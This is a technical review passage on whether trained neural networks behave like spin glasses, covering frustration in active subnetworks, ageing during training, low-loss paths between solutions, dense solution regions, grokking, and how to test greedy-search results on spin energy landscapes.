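The frustration index covers all of a network's weights, but ReLU sets many neurons to zero for any given image. A neuron at zero passes nothing on, so its weights don't affect how the network responds to small changes in that image. Wendin and colleagues therefore also measured the frustration of the active subnetwork, the part that remains when the neurons at zero for a given image are removed.

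To construct the active subnetwork, they ran an image through the network and removed every neuron that ReLU had set to zero, along with its couplings. In each max-pooling window, they kept only the coupling to the neuron with the largest value. At the output, they kept only the neuron for the predicted class, then removed all neurons that no longer had a path to it. They repeated this for about 500 images from ten ImageNet classes, and the active subnetwork was nearly always less frustrated than the whole network.

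Removing neurons can lower frustration even without training. This is another possible explanation for the result, which Wendin and colleagues read as a sign that training organises the weights so that each active part is even more ordered than the whole. Suppose the five-neuron network receives the inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 and has no biases. The input to h1 is 4 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 6, so h1 is active. The input to h2 is −2 × 2 − 6 × 1 = −10, so h2 is off. The active subnetwork consists of h1 and its three couplings, which form no loop. Its frustration is therefore zero whatever the signs of those three weights, compared with 0.105 for the whole network.

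Removing couplings from a larger network doesn't always have this effect. It can't increase the minimum unsatisfied strength, but it reduces the total strength, so the ratio can rise or fall. Still, an active subnetwork has fewer connections per neuron than the whole network, and by the cancellation argument a sparser network should have a lower ε even when its weights are random. Wendin and colleagues compared the active subnetworks only with the whole trained networks. Measuring the active subnetworks of freshly initialised networks on the same images would show how much of the reduction comes from training.

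## The view that trained networks are not glasses

A frustrated system is a glass only if it also relaxes ever more slowly after cooling, with parts of it trapped for long periods. The spins that Wendin and colleagues place on a network's neurons can't show this behavior because they stay fixed while the network operates. The weights do change during training, so if the training loss resembles a spin-glass energy, training should look like the relaxation of a glass.

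In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues found that large networks slow down during training, as glasses do, but then reach the bottom of the loss landscape and drift along it, which glasses don't. The team included Gérard Ben Arous and Yann LeCun, who had also worked on the 2015 mapping from the training loss to a spherical spin glass.

### Measuring how a glass ages

Physicists often study a glass by quenching it, which means cooling it suddenly from a temperature so high that its arrangement is random. Training resembles a quench in that it starts from random weights and then moves mostly downhill in loss, with some noise because SGD estimates the slope from small batches of examples.

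To see how the system moves, one waits for a time t_w after the quench, records its state, and compares it with the state a further time t later. For a network with M weights, the mean squared displacement is

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σ [w_i(t_w + t) − w_i(t_w)]².

In equilibrium, Δ depends only on t, but in a glass it also depends on t_w because of ageing, in which an older sample takes longer to move the same distance.

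For comparison, Baity-Jesi and colleagues used the spherical spin glass with three spins in each term, quenched to a temperature of 0.5, below its dynamical transition at about 0.612. Its displacement rises, plateaus while the spins move within a small region, then rises again. The second rise comes later in older samples.

A system can age without crossing energy barriers. After a quench, this spin glass moves downhill in energy, but it slows because fewer and fewer directions lead down. Crossing barriers would take exponentially long, so on any practical timescale the system stays near the energy of its highest and widest minima, above the ground state. Slow training alone therefore can't show whether a network is a glass. We need to know where training ends up and whether the ageing continues.

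### Flat directions in large networks

Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four kinds of ReLU network: one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and ResNet18, which has about 20 million weights. They used MNIST and two collections of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept the learning rate constant and usually continued training long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

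All four networks went through similar stages. At first the loss barely changed, and the displacement didn't depend on t_w. Then the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the network aged. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided the displacement curves by the strength of the gradient noise, the curves for different waiting times nearly coincided. They had the shape expected from diffusion, the random motion of a particle.

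Unlike the networks, the spin glass stays above its minimum energy, continues to age, and has a plateau in its displacement curve. The energy difference is a direct problem for the 2015 mapping, which used the band of minima above the ground state to explain where training ends, because the networks reached the minimum of their loss.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowing to a growing number of flat directions, along which the weights can change with almost no effect on the loss. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons supports this explanation, because it aged like the others even though it closely resembles a model that provably has no bad local minima when the hidden layer is wide enough.

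The evidence is less complete for the largest network, ResNet18, which did not train long enough to reach a clear final stage. Curves from still deeper networks coincided less well. Dividing by the noise at time t_w is also an approximation, because the noise keeps changing.

The result depends on network size. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10 and trained on CIFAR-10, the loss levelled off above zero. The displacement curves now coincided at short times and separated later according to age, much as in the spin glass. From this they conjectured a phase transition between overparameterised networks, which have enough weights to fit the training data and many flat directions to move along, and underparameterised networks, which have too few weights and a rugged, glassy landscape. One small network is weak evidence for a general transition, but it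 suggests that the spin-glass description may suit underparameterised networks, which engineers try not to build.

### Missing cages

In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025) compared neural networks with structural glasses, such as window glass, in which crowded particles block one another's movement. They trained about 10,000 networks, mostly to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Each network had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, and took only ten numbers per image as input.

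Without a penalty on large weights, the final loss fell from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ as the networks grew, with the change at roughly 0.18 weights per training image. With a penalty of (λ/2)|W|², the only minimum above a λ of about 0.03 had every weight at zero. Below that value, separate runs ended in distinct minima with different losses, so some of these loss landscapes do have the many minima expected of a glass.

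To study how the weights move, they trained each network with SGD, then switched to a simulation that combines the exact downhill force with thermal noise at temperature T. They measured the share of weights that stayed within a small distance of their positions at t_w, and defined the relaxation time as the time this share took to drop to 90%.

| Behaviour | Structural glass | Network with a weight penalty | Underparameterised network | Overparameterised network |
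|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation time on cooling | diverges above T = 0 | levels off | levels off | grows as 1/T |
| Plateau from caging | yes | no | no | no |
| Ageing | yes | at low T | at low T | no |
| Separate fast and slow groups | yes | yes | yes | on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 |

The first row matters most because a diverging relaxation time defines a glass. In the overparameterised networks, the relaxation time also diverges as T approaches zero, but this is trivial because the loss is flat around the weights, so only noise moves them, and the noise vanishes at zero temperature.

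Caging is the temporary trapping of a particle by its neighbours, which produces a plateau in the displacement. Kerr Winter and Janssen saw a small plateau at low temperatures in two of the three kinds of network. They ruled out caging because the plateau remained at T = 0, where there is no thermal noise to help a weight escape.

They also report two quantitative similarities. The share of unmoved weights falls as about t^−0.48, close to the t^−0.5 of a simplified theory of structural glasses. Curves for different temperatures also coincide when time is rescaled, as they do in glasses, but at short and intermediate times rather than long ones. Neither similarity is strong evidence of glassiness, because Kerr Winter and Janssen's own formula for independently diffusing weights, which involves no landscape, also falls as t^−0.5 at long times. The formula depends on time and temperature only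 through their product, so its curves coincide after rescaling too. The ageing and the separation into fast and slow weights are harder to dismiss.

In underparameterised networks, Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw signs of trapping, but Kerr Winter and Janssen did not. The networks differed in depth, task and source of noise, any of which may explain the disagreement. The results do mean that having too few weights doesn't guarantee full glassy behaviour.

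Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that cages are missing because basins in the loss landscape have no typical size. In a structural glass, the particle diameter sets the cage size. A basin in weight space may be narrow in some directions and extend very far in others.

### Paths between trained networks

If basins extend that far, two separately trained networks might lie in the same one. One way to check is to measure the loss along a straight line between their weights. The loss usually rises steeply along this line, which suggests a barrier, but other paths might avoid it.

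In 2018, two groups searched for better ones. Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a method that is simple in its basic form:

1. Train two networks from different random starts and hold their weights, A and B, fixed.
2. Choose a third set of weights, C, and join A to C and C to B by straight lines.
3. Pick a random point on this bent path, calculate the gradient of the loss there, and move C so that the loss at that point falls. Repeat this many times.

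Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method chemists use to find the route of a reaction. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between A and B. Each network moved downhill at right angles to the chain, while spring-like forces kept the spacing even. The method added networks where the loss was still high. Both groups found paths on which the loss stayed low all the way.

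A network with two weights, a and b, shows how a bent path between two solutions can keep the loss lower than a straight one. For input x, let the network's output be abx and the correct answer be x, and take (ab − 1)² as the loss. The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give zero loss. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, (1.25, 1.25), the loss is 0.32. If the path instead runs straight from each setting to (1, 1), the loss never exceeds 0.016.

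The setting (−2, −0.5) also has zero loss, but every path to it from (2, 0.5) passes through a = 0, where the loss is 1. This barrier is real, but a second hidden neuron removes it. The second neuron's contribution can grow until it produces the whole output, while b shrinks to zero. The first neuron's a can then change from 2 to −2 without affecting the output, and b can move to −0.5 as the second neuron's contribution shrinks back to zero. The loss stays at zero throughout. Extra neurons can therefore join valleys that are separate in a smaller network.

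A path of nearly constant loss between two trained networks shows that no barrier as high as those in a spherical spin glass separates them, because any path puts an upper limit on the barrier. A failed search for such a path is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the method missed one. According to Baity-Jesi and colleagues, Freeman and Bruna showed in 2016 that such paths exist for certain networks and that the rise in loss along them shrinks as the network grows.

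Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, mention later work arguing that this connectivity appears once one network's hidden neurons are reordered to match the other's.

Still, these paths join solutions that training found. They can't rule out isolated minima elsewhere that training never visits.

### Data with structure

In *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, Mézard (2023) argues that the classical theory makes the wrong assumption about the training data, which serve as the quenched disorder. It usually treats each input as a list of independent random numbers, with labels that are either random or given by a simple fixed rule. Mézard, who helped develop spin-glass theory, says that the landscapes of deep networks look different from those theorists have studied. Training finds low-loss weights close to its starting point, and such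 weights are not sparse.

Real inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a digit. The distance between neighbouring images shrinks as P^(−1/D) as the number of images P grows, which gives an estimate of the data's effective dimension, D. For MNIST, D is about 15, so doubling the dataset brings neighbours about 4.5% closer, compared with 0.09% if the images filled all 784 dimensions. D is about 7 for images of the digit 1 alone, about 13 for the digit 8, and about 35 for CIFAR-10.

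The data have other structure besides low dimension. Pixels are correlated over long distances, words in a text can depend on something written pages earlier, and objects are made of parts that have parts of their own.

Theorists can include some of the structure of real data in their models. In the hidden manifold model, each input starts as a short list of random numbers, which a fixed random matrix and a nonlinear function turn into a long one. Replica methods still work on this model because the signals reaching the hidden neurons become Gaussian. But this also makes the model equivalent to one with a certain kind of Gaussian data, so it leaves out whatever makes real data different from Gaussian data of that kind.

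Mézard lists structure as one of three explanations for why training is easy, along with network architecture and the training algorithm. His argument about structure removes a reason to expect a glass, but it doesn't rule one out. Structured labels also aren't necessary for reaching zero training error, since sufficiently large networks can fit random labels too.

### Rare regions crowded with solutions

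Some physicists accept that training avoids the traps of a glass but still use spin-glass theory, arguing that training finds solutions that the usual calculations miss. Zecchina and Perrupato explain this with the binary perceptron, a single layer of N weights that can each be only +1 or −1. The network must give the right label, +1 or −1, to each of P random inputs. If the labels are also random, solutions exist when P/N is below about 0.833.

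Several algorithms solve the binary perceptron efficiently, even though its landscape is glassy by criteria that suggest learning should be infeasible. A solution drawn uniformly at random is almost certainly isolated, and reaching the next one requires flipping a number of weights proportional to N, the total number of weights. Physicists compare this landscape to a golf course, flat with a few tiny holes. It also has exponentially many local minima, which trap standard Monte Carlo searches.

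To find out why, researchers weighted each solution by the number of other solutions at a chosen distance, raised to a power y, instead of counting all solutions equally. A large y favours solutions with many neighbours. The local entropy is the logarithm of the number of neighbours, divided by N. The replica calculation shows that, alongside the isolated solutions, there are dense regions where the local entropy is positive at all small distances. These regions contain a negligible share of all solutions, but many algorithms end up in them, and their solutions also classify new inputs well.

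The calculation becomes inconsistent above P/N ≈ 0.77, which Zecchina and Perrupato take as a sign that the densest region breaks into separate pieces. They conjecture that learning becomes hard for every efficient algorithm above this ratio, although solutions exist up to 0.833.

They also review a model of overparameterisation in which a fixed random layer turns each input into N features and training chooses N binary weights to combine them. With too few weights, no solution exists. With somewhat more, solutions exist but are isolated or lie in disconnected clusters. With more still, the dense clusters merge and algorithms succeed, although isolated solutions that generalise poorly remain far more numerous.

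This calculation offers a way to reconcile the glass picture with the evidence against it. Displacement measurements and connecting paths describe only the regions that training reaches, so most solutions could lie in a glassy part of the landscape without affecting either. But that part would then explain little about successful training. The calculation also concerns simple models with binary weights. In the negative perceptron that Annesi studied, which has real-valued weights, the solutions form a connected, star-shaped set.

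### The volume around a trained solution

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measured a form of local entropy in small trained networks, using real images. This quantity comes from a spin-glass construction by Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) explains that solutions with higher local entropy at every distance up to some radius lie in wider, flatter minima.

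Take a trained network with n weights and biases, and consider all settings at a distance r√n from it. These form a shell. Bae and Jeong calculate

φ(r) = (1/n) ln ⟨exp(−100 L)⟩

where L is the loss, including a small penalty on large weights, and the angle brackets denote an average over the shell. Settings with a low loss dominate this average, so φ measures how much of the shell still consists of good solutions.

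Good settings are too rare to find by sampling the shell uniformly. Bae and Jeong therefore start with many random points and introduce the loss in stages, copying the promising points and discarding the others. They tested the method on a perceptron that can be solved independently with the replica method, and their estimates moved towards the replica result as the system grew.

The main networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 2,461 parameters. They learned to separate odd from even digits in 512 MNIST images. Bae and Jeong flipped each label with a probability between 0 and 0.5, at which point the labels are random, without changing the images. Every network they analysed classified its own training set perfectly, even with random labels.

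Flipping more labels made the low-loss volume shrink faster close to the solution. At the highest noise levels, the volume then grew again over an intermediate range of distances. A separate experiment with points on a plane varied only how finely the two labels were mixed. At r = 1, settings weighted by their loss correctly classified about 93% of the training points when the labels formed large regions, compared with 60% when the labels were most mixed.

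These experiments give Mézard's argument some direct support, since the same images with less orderly labels produce a tighter landscape. They also show that methods from spin-glass theory can be useful on networks that may not be glasses. They don't detect a glass transition, and because each measurement describes the surroundings of one solution, it can't show whether a second trained network lies in the same region or is separated from it by a barrier.

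### Poor minima without random data

A network can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to random disorder. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied a student network that learns to imitate a fixed teacher network. Both networks sum the outputs of a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The loss is the squared error averaged over a Gaussian input distribution, so there is no finite training set to act as quenched disorder.

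The loss depends only on the overlaps between the neurons' weight vectors, which measure how closely each student neuron aligns with the other student neurons and with the teacher neurons. This reduces a problem with many weights to a manageable set of equations. Huang and colleagues solved these equations for the local minima and followed training from 10,000 random starts. The runs with 17 teacher neurons ended as follows.

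| Student neurons pointing the wrong way | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

When student and teacher are the same size, most runs fail. Some student neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match, and the others adjust to cancel the resulting error. Turning a wrong neuron around would undo this cancellation, so the student stays where it is. The final losses cluster at a few separate levels, one for each number of wrong neurons.

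Adding one neuron removes all of these minima that have a single wrong neuron, because it creates a direction in which the loss decreases. Minima with two or more wrong neurons can persist in a new form. It is unclear how much a second extra neuron helps, because one table in the paper reports 99.63% and another reports 77.50% for what appears to be the same method.

Poor minima do trap training in these finite networks, but they are orderly, and the student's own neurons create them. Getting stuck therefore does not by itself show that a network is a glass. "Overparameterised" here describes the student relative to the teacher, whereas Kerr Winter and Janssen use it for the number of weights relative to the number of images.

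### Grokking as slow relaxation

The most explicit recent defence of the glass analogy is *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025). In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly but fails on new examples, then much later suddenly learns to handle them. The paper also treats the training loss as an energy. It compares memorising the training data to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and the later improvement to the glass slowly relaxing to a more stable state.

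Zhang and colleagues studied transformers on arithmetic tasks. They used Wang-Landau sampling, the method that Stosic and colleagues applied to spin energies, to estimate how many weight settings have a given training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this number is the entropy. They found a strong "high-entropy advantage", meaning that among settings with the same training loss, typical ones generalise better. They also built an experimental optimiser, WanD, on the same sampling idea. They report that it eliminates grokking and finds solutions that generalise despite having large weights, which contradicts the theory that grokking is only a matter of the weights shrinking to the right size.

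Like glasses, the networks are slow and out of equilibrium. The analogy doesn't extend to isolated valleys, because the sampling revealed no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising. This is compatible with Baity-Jesi and colleagues' account, in which a system can slow down dramatically without barriers to cross.

The transformer result from Zhang and colleagues fits less well with the rare dense regions. In the perceptron models that Zecchina and Perrupato review, typical solutions generalise poorly and rare ones generalise well, whereas in the transformers typical settings generalise better. The two results concern different networks and tasks, and they also involve different meanings of "high entropy". Zecchina and Perrupato count the neighbours of one solution, while Zhang and colleagues count all the settings with a given loss and accuracy.

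A more direct test of replica symmetry breaking would compare many separately trained networks before and after grokking. Opus and Lu tried this with 64 networks learning addition modulo 113. Their program reordered the neurons' weights to make the networks comparable but left the biases in their old order, which changed what the networks computed. They reported the outcome as undetermined.

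## What does agreement between restarts show?

Wendin and colleagues took the close agreement between their 80 searches of each trained network as a sign that the spin energy landscape is "not particularly rugged around its ground states". A rugged landscape has many local minima separated by barriers, so a search that only moves downhill gets trapped. The inference is natural because, if the minima had many different energies, we would expect searches from different starting points to stop at different energies, and these did not.

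Wendin and colleagues also suggest a mechanism. Convolutional layers repeat their kernels, so many of their neurons have the same row sum, which the greedy algorithm uses to decide what to flip. They say that neurons with identical row sums all flip together, which simplifies the search. This is plausible because neurons in the same layer are not coupled to each other. Flipping one leaves the row sums of the others unchanged, so the algorithm will often flip them next. Large groups of neurons would then behave like single spins, and a landscape with fewer independent spins has room for fewer minima.

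However, the row sums are identical only if the neighbouring spins match too. Suppose a kernel with weights a and b slides along four inputs. If every spin is +1, the sum over the inputs is a + b for each of the three outputs. If the second input's spin is −1, the sums become a − b, b − a and a + b. The random flips before each search break many of the ties in this way. Untrained networks also have repeated kernels, as Wendin and colleagues point out, so the mechanism doesn't explain why a trained landscape in particular should be smooth. Counting how often all the neurons that share a kernel end a search with the same sign would test the mechanism.

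### Greedy search in a landscape known to be rugged

The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is a good test of the inference because its landscape is certainly rugged. Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues calculated in *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2017) that the expected number of local minima grows like exp(0.199N), where N is the number of spins. For 1,000 spins, that is about 10⁸⁶ minima. *A Simple Approach to the Complexity of Mean Field Ising Spin Glasses* (2026) calls this growth rate the complexity of the landscape.

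Greedy searches of this model nevertheless end at a predictable energy. *Quenches in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* averaged the final energy over 10,000 greedy runs for most system sizes, each with new couplings and a new random start, and extrapolated the results to an infinite system. The table compares this energy with others in the same model.

| Arrangement | Energy per spin | Share of ground-state depth |
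|---|---|---|
| Typical local minimum | −0.506 | 66% |
| End of a greedy search | −0.723 | 95% |
| End of a search that flips any unsatisfied spin at random | −0.726 | 95% |
| End of a reluctant search | −0.764 | 100% |
| Ground state | −0.763 | 100% |

The uncertainty in the three search results is about 0.001, so the energy from the reluctant search is consistent with the ground state. Each search rule stops at its own characteristic energy, and two of the three stop well above the ground state. None stops at the energy of a typical minimum. Agreement between greedy runs therefore partly reflects the greedy rule and can't show that the runs came close to the best arrangement.

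The reason for the agreement is self-averaging. The energy per spin is an average over a huge number of spins, so random differences between runs largely cancel. In networks as large as those of Wendin and colleagues, the values would agree even without a search. If we set every spin by a fair coin toss, the unsatisfied share e(s) has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√(ΣJ²) / (2Σ|J|)

where both sums count each coupling once. For weights with a roughly Gaussian distribution, this is about 0.63 divided by the square root of the number of couplings. ShuffleNet has the fewest couplings of the seven networks, 280 million, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.00004. Eighty random arrangements of its spins would almost certainly all score between 0.4998 and 0.5002, although no two of them would have anything in common. The formula doesn't apply to arrangements that a search has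 selected, but their scores are still averages over hundreds of millions of couplings.

In a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with 1,000 spins, the energies in the table correspond to an e(s) of about 0.480 for a typical minimum, 0.471 for a greedy search and 0.470 for the ground state, so a typical minimum is only 0.01 above the ground state. The trained networks have an estimated ε of about 0.4, which is 0.1 below the random value. If the greedy search missed 5% of the available depth, as it does in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the true ε would be about 0.394. The percentage may differ for trained networks, but all 80 runs could fall short by this much and still agree.

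A quick search doesn't imply a smooth landscape either. Liu and Kunisky (2025), in *Empirical universality and non-universality of local dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, found that the number of greedy flips grows roughly as N^1.1 for a wide range of coupling distributions. They also point out that Andrea Montanari's more complicated 2018 algorithm gets within a fraction of a percent of the ground-state energy despite the exponentially many minima. So even a search that provably reached almost the lowest energy would not show that a landscape has few traps.

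The agreement rules out a spin-energy landscape in which searches often end in each of a few broad valleys of clearly different depths. In that case, the 80 values would have formed separate groups, as the training losses of Huang and colleagues' small student networks did.

### Equal energies and unrelated arrangements

Whether two searches found the same valley depends on their final arrangements, which can differ greatly even when their energies are almost equal. One example is the ferromagnet with its left half up and its right half down, described earlier as a trap without frustration. On a lattice of 1,000 × 1,000 spins, only 1,000 of the about two million couplings are unsatisfied, all of them across the boundary, so e(s) is 0.0005. This is almost the same energy as with every spin up, but the overlap between the two arrangements is zero.

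In *Metastable States in Spin Glasses and Disordered Ferromagnets*, Newman and Stein studied minima on lattices with irregular short-range couplings. They considered arrangements whose energy doesn't fall when any connected group of up to M spins flips, so an ordinary local minimum is the case M = 1. For any given M, almost all such arrangements have the same energy per spin, and almost every pair has zero overlap, as *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses* summarises the results. Comparing only the energies of these minima would therefore show agreement even though the arrangements differ.

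*The metastable minima of the Heisenberg spin glass* (2016) used nearly the same procedure as Wendin and colleagues, on spins that can point in any direction. It repeatedly started from a random arrangement, moved downhill to a minimum and stored it, but then calculated the overlaps between the stored minima. Without an external field, the overlaps clustered around zero, with a spread of about 1/√N. The paper notes that Parisi's earlier study of sudden cooling also agrees with zero overlap.

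These models have random couplings, unlike a trained network. But *Statistics of energy levels and zero temperature dynamics for deterministic spin models* found that a model whose couplings follow a fixed formula also has many arrangements with almost the same energy as the ground state but little overlap with it. In lattice spin glasses, Shen and colleagues looked at clusters of spins that can flip together with little energy, and found almost no correlation between a cluster's size and the energy needed to flip it.

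Low frustration doesn't guarantee a smooth landscape either. *Local minima in disordered mean-field ferromagnets* (2019) considers magnets in which every pair of spins has a random coupling that is never negative. These magnets have no frustration, but their number of local minima grows without limit as N increases. The paper doesn't determine how fast the number grows.

### How similar were the starting arrangements?

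Restarts explore a landscape well only if they begin in different places. The million random flips before each search don't fully scramble the larger networks. How much of the original arrangement survives depends on the number of neurons, n. Each flip has a 1/n chance of reversing any particular spin, which multiplies that spin's average value by 1 − 2/n. After a million flips, the expected overlap with the original arrangement is therefore about

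exp(−2,000,000/n).

The expected overlap between two separately scrambled starts is the square of this number. The last three columns below are calculated from the published node counts, not measured.

| Network | Neurons (millions) | Share of spins flipped | Overlap with the unflipped start | Overlap between two starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (both versions) | 4.80 | 17% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
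| ShuffleNet | 3.91 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| SqueezeNet | 3.27 | 23% | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| ResNet18 | 3.01 | 24% | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| AlexNet (MATLAB) | 0.94 | 44% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 0.73 | 47% | 0.06 | 0.004 |

The calculation assumes that the program can pick the same neuron more than once. The published pseudocode could also mean that exactly a million different spins start at −1, but neither version of AlexNet has that many neurons. For GoogLeNet, this second reading would lower the overlap between two starts to 0.34, so the starts would still be far from independent.

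Similar starts can't be the main reason for the agreement, because searches of the two AlexNets began from almost unrelated arrangements and their results agreed as well. But similar starts would complicate any comparison of the final arrangements. If two searches of GoogLeNet ended with an overlap of 0.4, we couldn't tell whether the landscape had led them to similar arrangements or the overlap was left over from their starts. Setting each initial spin by a fair coin toss would avoid this problem with almost no extra computation.

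### Overlaps and barriers

In *Monotonicity, frustration, and ordered response* (2010), Iacono and Altafini, one of whom co-wrote the neural-network study fifteen years later, ran such searches from many random starts on biological networks in which each link either activates or inhibits. They counted how many spins differed between the final arrangements, or minima, taking into account that flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged. They also measured the energy along paths from the best minima to poorer ones, flipping the differing spins one at a time.

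| Network | Unsatisfied links at the minimum | Best minima | Barriers around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 11% | one compact group | high and steep |
| Metabolism in yeast | 15–17% | one compact group | less steep |
| Signalling from the EGF receptor | 21–23% | two broad groups | no clear boundary |

The percentages come from upper and lower bounds that Iacono and Altafini calculated for each network. All three landscapes had many local minima around the best ones. The least frustrated network had the steepest barriers, so the amount of frustration didn't predict how easily a search could move around. These networks have at most 1,475 nodes, but overlaps are also easy to calculate for millions of neurons, because eighty searches give 3,160 pairs of final arrangements and each pair's overlap takes one multiplication per neuron.

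If the absolute overlaps between a trained network's final arrangements were close to 1, the searches would have found nearly the same arrangement or its mirror image. This would strongly support Wendin and colleagues, provided the starts were independent. Overlaps near zero would mean that the equal energies belong to unrelated arrangements, as in the spin-glass models. Several separate peaks in the distribution of overlaps would suggest a few distinct valleys in the energy landscape.

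Removing the global flip may not be enough. In AlexNet, pooling layers divide the network into blocks, and the only couplings between neighbouring blocks are the weak ones that Wendin and colleagues assigned to pooling. Flipping an entire block therefore changes the energy very little. Two searches could find the same arrangement within every block but have a low total overlap because some blocks are flipped relative to others. Detecting this would require calculating the absolute overlap for each block separately.

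Low overlaps would not prove that the landscape is rugged, since a wide flat valley can also contain very different arrangements. A search for a low-energy path between the final arrangements could distinguish the two cases, much like searches for low-loss paths between trained networks. As with networks, a failed search would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because flipping the differing spins in random order tests only a few of the possible paths.

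The barriers could also be hard to detect on the scale of ε. Aspelmeier and Moore (2021), in *Free energy barriers in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, argue that the minima simulations find in large systems have barriers of at least order 1, possibly growing as N^(1/3). For a million spins, N^(1/3) is 100, while the ground-state energy is about −763,000. A barrier of that size would be a negligible share of the total energy but would still stop any search that accepts only downhill flips. In a trained network, it therefore makes more sense to compare barriers with the energy change from flipping a typical neuron.

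### More restarts, null models and stronger searches

Another check is to plot the lowest energy found against the number of restarts. If it keeps falling, the search has not finished. A flat curve is less informative in a large network, because self-averaging makes the energies from different restarts so similar. The lowest of 80 independent values from a normal distribution is typically about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the curve falls very little when the standard deviation is tiny.

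A search is also unlikely to find the ground state of a large rugged landscape by luck. *Energy-Decreasing Dynamics in Mean-Field Spin Models* tested greedy search on a model with a known ground state and needed up to a billion starts for a system of only 69 spins. The average number of flips needed to find the ground state grew as exp(0.20N), where N is the number of spins, so adding 100 spins would multiply it by nearly 500 million. Many independent starts leading to exactly the same lowest arrangement would be much better evidence of a simple landscape.

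The null models could show whether the agreement is related to training. Wendin and colleagues ran two searches on each randomised network, one from the unflipped arrangement and the other after a million flips. The difference between the two results measures how much the search varies on one network, and 80 networks of each kind provide enough pairs for a good estimate. The overall spread of the null values is not a fair comparison, because it also includes differences between networks. If paired searches of the randomised networks agree as closely as searches of the trained one, the agreement can't be a sign of what training did. If they agree less closely, training may have changed the landscape, and overlaps would show whether it brought the minima together.

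A stronger search would test whether the greedy algorithm gets trapped. Simulated annealing can escape shallow traps because it sometimes accepts a flip that raises the energy, with a probability that falls as the program lowers an artificial temperature. Parallel tempering runs copies at several temperatures and lets them exchange arrangements, so a copy stuck at a low temperature can escape through a higher one. Population annealing cools many copies together, duplicating low-energy ones and discarding others at each step.

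If one of these methods found an ε well below the greedy value, the greedy search must have been stuck, and its 80 results would have agreed on a value that was too high. If none of them did, the case for a smooth landscape would be stronger, though all the methods might fail in the same way. Parallel tempering and population annealing can also sample arrangements at a fixed low temperature, as a test of replica symmetry breaking requires. The end points of greedy searches don't suit this test because they can have zero overlap whether or not replica symmetry breaks.

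### Lower bounds

Semidefinite relaxation can give a lower bound on ε, which searches can't. It replaces each spin with an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and the product of two spins with the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Spins are the special case where all the arrows lie along one line, so the best arrangement of arrows satisfies at least as much coupling strength as the best arrangement of spins. The arrow problem also has efficient algorithms, unlike the spin problem.

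DasGupta, Enciso and colleagues, in *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems*, applied the method to frustration in biological networks. A random plane splits the arrows into two groups, which turns them back into spins. On average, these spins are guaranteed to satisfy at least 87.9% as many interactions as the optimum. In their tests, the results were usually much closer to the optimum.

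The same guarantee limits how loose the lower bound can be. If the best arrangement of a trained network satisfies 60% of the coupling strength, the relaxation can't give a figure above 0.6/0.879, or 68%, so the lower bound on ε would be at least 0.32. For an untrained network whose true ε is close to 0.5, the lower bound would be at least about 0.43. The searches have already found arrangements with an e(s) of about 0.4 in trained networks, so a lower bound of 0.43 for untrained networks would prove that the trained ones are less frustrated, regardless of how good the greedy search is.

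Standard versions of the method need too much memory for millions of neurons, because they store a cosine for every pair. Another bound needs less memory because it uses only λ, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric coupling matrix. For n spins, the sum of J_ij s_i s_j over all coupled pairs can't exceed nλ/2. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model λ is 2, so the bound on the energy is −1 per spin, compared with a true minimum of −0.763. The bound could be looser for a trained network, but even a loose bound limits how far the greedy value can be from the ground-state energy. If a bound came close to the greedy value, the search would have nearly reached the ground-state energy, but the number of valleys at that energy would remain unknown.

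### A smooth spin landscape and a smooth loss landscape

Wendin and colleagues say their result may help explain why simple training algorithms usually succeed, although it does not by itself provide information about training. Two small examples show that smoothness in one kind of landscape doesn't imply smoothness in the other.

The two-weight network used earlier to illustrate paths between solutions has no loops, so it has no frustration. If neither weight is zero, the only local minima of its spin energy are a ground state and its mirror image. But the network's loss, (ab − 1)², has two valleys with a barrier between them.

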